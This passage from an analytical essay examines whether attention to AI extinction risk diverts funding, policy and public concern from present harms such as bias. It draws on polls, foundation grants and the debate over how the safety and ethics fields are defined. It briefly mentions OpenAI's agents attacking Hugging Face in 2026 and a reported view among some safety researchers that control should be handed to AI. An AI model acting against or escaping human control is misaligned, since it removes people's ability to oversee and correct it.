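**Searches.** Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in other topics moved with interest in existential risk, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that nothing else moved both sets of searches, which is implausible in a spring when OpenAI released GPT-4. It is still the only one of the five designed to separate the effect of extinction talk from that of the AI boom.

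Prominent AI ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge in extinction coverage in spring 2023. This is a very weak causal test, because nearly everyone who wrote about AI was gaining readers. Some of the researchers may have gained followers by attacking the extinction story, in which case it gave them a platform but also took up their time.

The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding AI ethics groups through 2023, and Gebru's institute received a new Ford grant that August. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in priorities that spring might not have affected grants by December. But later evidence also suggests that their support continued. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve people and communities.

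People who defend extinction research sometimes point out that nobody says concern about climate change distracts from air pollution. Grunewald was not sure the comparison helped, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and climate change may have drawn attention away from it. Even a good analogy would not show whether attention to extinction has crowded out AI's present harms.

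Critics can point to large sums given to work on existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical philosophy paper, cites the more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute as a sign of the idea's influence. The paper dates the money to 2024, when journalists reported its size, but Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it in 2021. At about the same time, he gave a similar windfall to Covid relief in India. If he had never heard of existential risk, it seems more likely that he would have given the rest to pandemic relief than to research on biased software.

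Research on bias and misinformation did lose money in the United States, for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation that no longer matched the Trump administration's priorities.

### What official texts cover

Many American states set up committees to study AI just as extinction was becoming news, so their reports offer a useful check. Eighteen state committees had published reports, and all but Vermont's committee dated from 2023 or later. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 committees' reports and compared the risks in them with those in 65 research documents from a widely used database.

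| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours | 48% | 0% |

None of the committees' reports mentioned rogue AI, the danger at the centre of AI safety. Most discussed discrimination, though often briefly. Critics would object to the gaps on power and the environment, but discussion of rogue AI cannot have crowded those subjects out.

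Migineishvili and colleagues' findings suggest that industry influence and optimism about AI are more likely than attention to extinction to crowd out present harms. The state committees wrote more about benefits than risks in every sector, and treated the spread of AI as inevitable. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups. But advocates worried about extinction have concentrated on a few capitals, so the state committees are a poor guide to what happened in London or Washington.

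The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both kinds of danger. It regulates software used in hiring, credit and policing, and puts separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025, after the duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, as part of a package to lighten the burden on business. The Commission's stated reasons were cost and unfinished technical standards, though a critic could read the postponement as putting far-off danger ahead of present harms.

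The critics' best example is the summit that British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It had four round tables on risk, and by Grunewald's count three of them dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The fourth covered bias, democracy and human rights. Time at the two-day meeting was limited, so these subjects did compete for it. The organisers replied that they did not mean to play down bias, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle it better. It is hard to say whether bias got less attention than it otherwise would have, because there might have been no summit without the fear of dangerous AI.

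A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term dangers it listed were security threats, including cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The paper adds that neither fear of extinction nor this kind of attention to immediate harm captures what AI may do in poorer countries, and cites misinformation campaigns already seen in Kenya.

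The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, of January 2025, had a section on bias next to the one on loss of control, and others on privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment. Some critics say that the report neglects bias, which is wrong about that edition. They have a better case against the second edition, of February 2026, which narrowed its scope to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer gave bias its own section. But it kept sections on both loss of control and the effect on jobs, so the editors did not simply replace present harms with future ones.

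### Why Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

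Concern about extinction does not seem to have driven this change, even though the institute was created out of fear of catastrophe and explicitly dropped bias, as the critics predicted. The institute took on more ordinary crime, including fraud and child abuse, which are present harms. Its new remit looks much like the list of immediate dangers that the House of Lords committee had drawn up when it warned against apocalyptic thinking.

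The politics of that week are a likelier explanation. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle's department presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth. The mention of free speech also echoed a complaint of the American right, which had come to see work on bias as censorship.

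The United States made similar choices. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its July AI plan, the administration told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but kept the testing of advanced models for national security dangers. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, scorned people who feared extinction, so they were probably not responsible for the policy.

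A weaker form of the critics' charge still holds. Lazar and Nelson worried in 2023 that a narrow, technical idea of safety would determine what governments funded. By 2025, that idea had let both governments continue "safety" work while dropping the part about discrimination. Concern about extinction did not make them want to drop it, but may have made doing so easier.

### Four verdicts

The evidence on public concern counts against the argument that attention to extinction distracts people from present harms. People who read about catastrophe still worry about present harms a few minutes later, but the effect of years of such reading is unknown. A much better test would have been to survey the same people before and after Coxon's resignation and ask them to rank the dangers instead of rating each one.

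The claim about media coverage has little support, though the studies of it end in October 2024. Researchers could test whether a sudden extinction story displaces other coverage by counting the same newsrooms' weekly stories on bias, labour and surveillance before and after 8 September 2026. That date is suitable because the extinction coverage followed a resignation rather than a new product, which would have changed all AI news at once.

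Nobody has shown whether AI ethics lost money to extinction research. Lists of grants show only what funders chose. To find out, researchers would need to see which applications foundations and research agencies turned down, and what they funded instead.

The claim that attention to extinction crowds present harms off policy agendas is false for the American state committees and unproven for legislation in general. It holds in a limited way for the Bletchley summit, where existential risk took up most of the discussion of danger, and perhaps for the bodies the British government built around the summit. Comparing the AI Security Institute's spending and staff by subject before and after February 2025 would show how much work on bias it gave up and what replaced it.

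## Is concern about extinction confined to the privileged?

If Gebru is right that billionaires fear AI because nothing else threatens them, the fear should weaken as incomes fall. The donors who pay for work on preventing extinction are very rich, and the researchers who do it are mostly well-educated men. But many more people share the worry without acting on it, and their worry doesn't follow the same pattern.

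### Who pays

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are still the field's most important donors. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that their organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community. The $530 million that Justen counted for AI risk is about a fifteenth of that, though the two totals may cover different periods. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell recommends charities that help people in poor countries.

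That commitment counts against the complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's moral concern increasingly extends only to other effective altruists. But *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that expected wealth from AI explains the size of the commitment. If so, the budget for mosquito nets now depends partly on the value of AI companies.

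The movement has relied on a volatile fortune before. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, two months before FTX collapsed. Some recipients had to return money, which still worries organisations hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

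The new money could be far greater. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the cost of this matching to other shareholders as a surprise in the company's accounts.

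Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard found charities for global health, cash transfers and wild animals preparing to ask for some of the money. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But even a small part of the pledge would transform AI safety. One percent of the $112 billion is $1.12 billion, about twice what the field's largest funder has given since 2016, by Justen's count.

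Foundations concerned with present harms can expect less new money. Ford, MacArthur and their partners set aside $500 million for Humanity AI, or $100 million a year. By Justen's figures, Open Philanthropy spent an average of $50 million to $60 million a year on AI risk, so the older foundations were not vastly outspent. But half of one percent of the Anthropic founders' pledge would exceed Humanity AI's entire budget. This comparison of the two fields is only rough, because the totals leave out universities, governments and companies, and Humanity AI covers more than the subjects AI ethics researchers study.

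### Objections to Anthropic's money

Two months before Anthropic went public, Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the IPO would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to a movement that had already shown it could not be trusted with a fortune. Torres's main evidence is Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill encouraged to earn as much as possible so he could donate it. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of promoting the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when Bankman-Fried flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. Torres also cites the $18.5 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent body spent on a country house in Oxfordshire.

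These complaints about honesty and judgement apply to the movement's spending on malaria as much as to its spending on AI. They are a good reason to want outsiders to supervise large grants. They give less reason to expect the Anthropic money to end like the FTX money, since Anthropic sells a real product. One of Transformer's interviewees also pointed out that nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the company later failed.

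Some effective altruists worry instead that the donors will reward work that suits their employer. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* ("Moloch" is the movement's nickname for a bad outcome that nobody intends) argues that organisations whose research improves Anthropic's products or supports its policies will do well, while those that want the company to slow down or stop, such as the campaign group PauseAI, will get little. Thousands of separate donors with similar views would produce this result without anyone ordering it. This assumes that employees will give to similar groups, which they may not. Once the shares can be transferred, the prediction can be tested by comparing grants to groups that work with Anthropic with grants to groups that oppose it.

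The movement and the company are close. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, another forum post, lists some of the connections. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, run by the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, to donate a tenth of his income. He once advised the foundation Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. When the post appeared, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that has some control over Anthropic. Staff also move between the two. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving the foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team that investigated how dangerous AI might be.

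Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he saw a risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. Daniel Filan, now at METR, compared the situation to one in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

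Connor Williams, who made the same objection on the day of the flotation, has since expanded on his other complaint that effective altruists are too willing to hand control to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, published on 5 December, Williams (2026) called that willingness mainstream in the movement and cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. Amodei had denied the previous week that he or Anthropic wanted this.

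Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, has the impression that the number is lower. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about a conference attendee who feared AI less than a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant people, but she did not think this view was common inside AI companies. An anonymous survey of safety researchers would be better evidence than Teslo's estimate or Sun's impression. If Teslo is even roughly right, the field differs from the public on whether people should stay in charge, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint about unrepresentative values becomes much more serious.

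### The fellows in Congress

The donors have also funded people working in government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and paid their salaries. Critics told Politico that the network was steering legislators to focus on distant catastrophes and to require licences for advanced models, which might help leading companies with ties to the foundation.

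Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and Horizon said it was not promoting a policy agenda. Even if both statements are true, the fellowship could still change which ideas legislators hear, because applicants are likely to have read about AI policy, and the foundation had funded much of what they would have read. But fellows paid by outside organisations are common in Congress. Politico itself reported that December that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were supporting another programme that placed AI fellows in Senate offices.

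The investigation is good evidence that a few rich people bought access that most citizens lack. Showing that this access influenced legislation would require comparing bills from offices with and without such fellows. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a wider strategy in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and so created a supply of trained people for companies, universities and the federal government.

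### Who does the work

In the most widely quoted survey of effective altruists, from 2024, 68.8 percent of respondents were men, 75 percent were white, and 70 percent leaned left (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Their average age was 32.4, and most were highly educated. Anyone who identified with the movement could take part, so the survey has no response rate and probably reached keen members more easily than casual ones.

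Some of these figures are less unusual than they look. Women receive between a fifth and a quarter of new computer science doctorates in North America, so effective altruism has a larger share of women than the discipline that trains many AI researchers. About 60 percent of Americans and 82 percent of people in England and Wales are white, and many effective altruists live in those countries. But the membership is very unrepresentative of the world's population, which is the natural comparison for a movement that aims to save humanity.

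AI safety researchers are also a different group from effective altruists, and seem to be more male. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that women are rare in the field, particularly in technical jobs. At a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, its reporter saw at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a fellowship for people who make videos about AI, asked how such a group could know what he needed. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born fellow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Seven of the dozen or so fellows were women, so recruiters can find women if they look outside the usual places.

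Black women such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji have been among the best-known figures in AI ethics, and AI safety has no equivalent, but a few famous researchers don't show who makes up a whole field. Like AI safety researchers, AI ethics researchers tend to have postgraduate degrees and work at universities, technology companies or foundation-funded institutes, so both fields are elite by education. The critics' point about experience still holds, because a researcher whose face is not recognised by facial recognition software learns something about it that her colleagues may miss.

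In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that concern about extinction extends well beyond AI companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at leading AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and only about 15 percent of those invited answered the previous one in the series.

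The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. The two findings are compatible, since someone can think that current systems don't threaten human survival and still see a one-in-ten chance that later ones will. Alexander's evidence counts against the idea that executives invented the fear to sell shares, but it does little to rebut the charge of privilege, because computer science professors are privileged too.

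### What the public fears

Polls show that a large share of Americans have this fear, although the proportion depends heavily on the question asked. The table combines a 2023 YouGov survey with four surveys from 2026, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

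| Pollster | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
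| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

These figures can't show how quickly the fear has grown, because fewer people will call a disaster likely than will admit to some concern about it. The last two polls also appeared after Coxon's resignation was widely reported. But even the lowest figure, 27 percent of registered voters, represents tens of millions of Americans, far more than have read Bostrom or applied for a grant.

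People who have worked in the technology industry are hardly more worried about extinction than adults in general. In the 2026 survey, YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults. If the fear spread mainly through Silicon Valley's culture, we would expect a wider gap, though many people who work in technology have never lived there.

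The best figures by income cover whether people expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, not whether they fear extinction. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) reported that 59 percent of Americans with household incomes below $50,000 expected more harm, compared with 30 percent of those with incomes above $200,000. The richer group was more optimistic, with 60 percent expecting more good. This does not settle Gebru's claim, because poorer respondents may be worried about losing their jobs rather than about extinction. To settle it, pollsters would need to break down answers to the extinction question by income and ethnicity.

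Transformer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. This contradicts the stereotype of the male doomsayer. A present harm can also look like an elite worry when concern about it rises with education. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 45 percent of college graduates were strongly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 25 percent of people who had not finished high school. That gap doesn't show that data centres use no water, and in the same way, who fears extinction most doesn't show whether the risk is real.

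### A common fear with a low priority

Many people who think AI may kill everyone give the subject little political importance. Only 6 percent of the 3,008 voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, while 2 percent thought it likely and included AI. These voters may doubt that politicians can do anything, or may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without really believing it.

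Extinction ranks low even when people compare only the dangers of AI. Seismic found that the public ranked it last, below job losses and damage to human relationships, and Transformer says this was true in every demographic group. CFG tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and got the same result, with messages about jobs and children doing best. CFG wrote its paper with Seismic, so the two findings are not independent, but other polls show a similar order of worries. In YouGov's survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac found Americans much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63 percent of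 voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt the creation of American jobs.

Mitchell said it was a privilege to ignore the harms happening now, and the rankings give her some support, since most people put those harms first. But if extinction comes last in every demographic group, the difference isn't simply between rich and poor. The people who devote their careers to extinction risk are unusual even among the well-off and well-educated, so income alone can't explain their concern. Their reading, friends and employers probably explain more, as Ahmed's study of recruitment suggests.

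### From Bannon to Sanders

Opposition to the AI industry has brought together Americans who agree on little else. In 2025 the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives, the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene fought a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to one. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, interviewed several opponents, and their reasons had little to do with extinction. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to keep a law protecting children. Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. The investor Roger McNamee thought companies talked about doom because they needed to raise trillions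 of dollars.

That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that no head of a leading American AI company had signed it. He said the statement divided the safety community between people who favour voluntary commitments by companies and people who want binding standards like those for medicines. He also said that an employee of a leading company had wanted to sign but feared for his career.

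By April 2026 Sanders, Bannon, Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had all endorsed another declaration, according to the institute's head of communications. It called for keeping people in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, and its supporters included unions and a conservative think tank. People can endorse both demands without thinking AI could kill everyone, so the endorsements are better evidence of distrust of the companies than of fear of extinction. Sun thinks the same distrust, rather than any technical worry, drives most of the public backlash.

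Critics on the right say that effective altruists manufactured this movement. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review article, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of campaign committees, charities and research groups. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter article, says that effective altruists founded Humans First to infiltrate the right. The group presents itself as the voice of ordinary Americans.

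Safety groups pay to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid a YouTube creator to make a video that got 1.6 million views, while all of its own videos together got about 8,000. But these campaigns came too late to have created the public's fear, since nearly half of Americans had already told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned.

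Conservatives have not become more concerned about extinction either. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023, and 44 percent were in September 2026. Among liberals, the share rose from 42 to 61 percent. If effective altruists set out to infiltrate the right, they have had little success. Party loyalty fits the split better, because liberals have watched AI companies grow close to President Trump, and his officials have made effective altruism an enemy. In September 2026, the Pentagon's slogan was "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini observes that public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the officials' campaign began.

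### Popular beliefs that serve the few

The polls refute the claim that only elites fear extinction, but not the charge of ideology, because a belief can serve a small group and still be popular. In 2002, roughly two-thirds of Americans wanted to abolish the federal estate tax, although only about 2 percent of estates were large enough to owe it. Some versions of the critics' case even require wide support. On Tommie Shelby's account, an ideology has to be common in a society, so a fear confined to a few billionaires would hardly qualify.

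The policies people want for AI are better evidence of whose interests their fear serves. Unlike voters who opposed the estate tax, who wanted what rich families wanted, voters who worry about AI mostly don't want what the companies want. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Altman and Amodei had also called for a slowdown that month, but a company can withdraw a request more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little.

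These polls cover everyone, not only people who fear extinction. Those who do might be more willing to trust Anthropic or OpenAI with a technology they consider too dangerous for anyone else. O'Sullivan thinks companies encourage this reaction. A pollster could look for it by asking people who expect a catastrophe whether they want a careful company to build superintelligence first or nobody to build it at all.

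## How researchers drew the line between safety and ethics

Researchers who worry about both extinction and deepfakes usually have to choose a field, because the people who award grants, run conferences and staff government institutes must decide whose work counts as "AI safety". In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied the arguments scientists use to influence such decisions, which he called boundary work. He found that scientists used these arguments to expand into another profession's territory, expel rivals, or protect their own autonomy.

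### Tyndall, the phrenologists and the Pentagon

The physicist John Tyndall wanted Victorian Britain to spend more on science, but the clergy and the engineers stood in his way. He described science as useful and tied to observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against the engineers, who had built telegraphs and steam engines with little obvious help from scientists.

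In the early nineteenth century, Edinburgh's anatomists used boundary work to expel their rivals, the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The anatomists argued that phrenology was too vague to test, had religious ambitions and relied on popular opinion. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, answered that the experts could not judge him fairly because they had already shown their contempt. The university refused him a chair. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but still excluded the phrenologists.

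Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy dates from 1982, when American officials wanted to limit what Soviet scientists could learn from open research. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in a report that universities produced basic knowledge, not military know-how, so secrecy rules should not apply to them. The report also stressed how much American technology owed to basic research, which was a reason to fund more of it.

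Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and scientists emphasise whichever side helps them at the time. Boundary work can also put the line in the right place. The anatomists had reputations to protect, but they were right about phrenology. Gieryn expected scientists in different specialities to argue in the same way, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have done so.

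### Who may use the word "safety"

Almost nobody opposes safety, so the word is valuable. Many researchers concerned with catastrophe use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, which lets specialists in one kind of danger speak as authorities on safety in general. This is expansion in Gieryn's sense, whether or not they intend it.

The division between safety and ethics shows in the frameworks AI companies use to set out the dangers that would make them add safeguards. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for racial discrimination. Two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

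*Whose Safety?* also tries to expand the definition of safety, but from the ethics side. It argues that the present definition determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias", and that nobody can achieve safety while leaving racism against Black people unaddressed. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in its sample mention race. But the researchers had instructed a language model to give each paper a single main class and to put research on discrimination under ethics, so their own definitions partly produced this result. It is more informative that only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, which suggests that people who study race seldom present their work as safety research.

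Safety engineers, who used the word "safety" long before either community, also object to how it is now used. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI researchers of "revisionism". Engineers define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and assess it for a particular system in a particular setting, so they have no standard test of "general" safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the international report that Bengio led, goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Gebru and Torres had already reached much the same conclusion. The engineers may well be right, but they also stand to gain, because their argument would make their profession the natural judge of AI.

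### Harding and Kirk-Giannini on what AI safety should be

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety, under which a project qualifies if it aims to reduce harm. Much of AI ethics would then count as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. Some would still fall outside the field. For example, a philosopher who asks whether a government has the right to let software make decisions about its citizens is asking about legitimacy, and may not be trying to reduce harm.

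Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but they often work by a different one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two departures. The more common is to reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. One influential paper, for example, defines safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, then adds an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". The other departure is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude anything that does not use engineers' methods.

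They call both departures unfortunate. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's standard topics belong together and whether using it helps reduce harm.

The catastrophic definition does badly on the first count because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material, so it would be odd to assign the two problems to different fields. The engineering definition, by contrast, would leave out the theoretical argument that intelligent agents tend to seek power, which is one of the field's founding ideas.

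To decide which definition of AI safety would reduce harm most, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The second and third must sometimes pass over a better project because it is the wrong kind, so they would probably prevent less harm. Defining safety as preventing future catastrophes also encourages gatekeeping. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the team that mentioned future superintelligence would get credit for safety research. Companies could also exploit this definition by talking about distant dangers while resisting rules on present ones.

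A safety researcher might object that catastrophic risks would get less attention under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not always prevent the most. They want safety and ethics research to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate teams for the two.

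They assume that a single community could compare the merits of all these projects. That comparison depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the two sides disagree about most. Specialisation can also reduce harm, as it does in medicine, where cardiologists and oncologists hold separate conferences but accept that both treat the sick. The broad definition is still an improvement, because researchers who want priority must argue about how much harm their work will prevent instead of who belongs to the field.

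### "Near-term", "long-term" and "alignment"

People who avoid arguing over "safety" often divide the subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues instead, but Bristow and colleagues object to those labels too. Bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is inaccurate, and it can suggest that people who study them are short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the other side sound farsighted, although failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade. The objection to "long-term" has become stronger since they wrote, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

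If someone loses a job because of biased software, calling the result a "misalignment" makes an injustice sound like a minor technical fault. The word "alignment" also suggests that engineers have a clear target to match a system to, but people disagree about whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to combine them. People in bad situations may also lower their expectations, so a system that gives them what they say they want may not serve their interests.

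### Hinton's remark about Gebru

AI ethics researchers often cite a remark by Geoffrey Hinton as proof that safety researchers look down on their work. He made it in a CNN (2023) interview on 2 May, just after leaving Google to warn about AI. The presenter, Jake Tapper, mentioned that Google had forced Gebru out and asked whether Hinton wished he had done more to support such whistleblowers. Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his, that it was easier to speak after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

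Taken literally, the last phrase is close to a truism, since biased software does not threaten to end the human race. But Tapper had asked Hinton about a colleague's treatment, not which danger was greater. A person can think extinction is the greater danger and still object when a company pushes out a critic. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out while he held a powerful position there.

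*Whose Safety?* quotes a later statement to Rolling Stone in which Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he similarly replied that once we are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would make every issue cease to matter, including malaria and war, so his reply cannot show how much attention any of them deserves today.

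Neither man said that fairness research was bad research. Other dismissals come closer to excluding it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Steven Byrnes described the claim that one danger distracts from another as "a thinly-disguised fight over group status". This turns the charge of ideology back on the critics, since it explains their belief by what they stand to gain. Bristow and colleagues also report that someone called AI ethics concerns "pet issues", but they withhold the reference to protect individuals, so readers cannot check who said it or how typical it was.

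### Safety as a religion

Gieryn noticed that scientists expel rivals with labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur". Critics of AI safety have used "pseudo-religious" in the same way, and Bristow and colleagues trace the comparison to religion to essays by Torres and by Richards and his co-authors. Other critics have called the fear of extinction a fetish. In July 2023 Emily Bender published an essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", which Bristow and colleagues cite for the view that safety work contains nothing of value. In the title, Bender rejects even the idea of a split, which would imply that the two groups had once belonged together.

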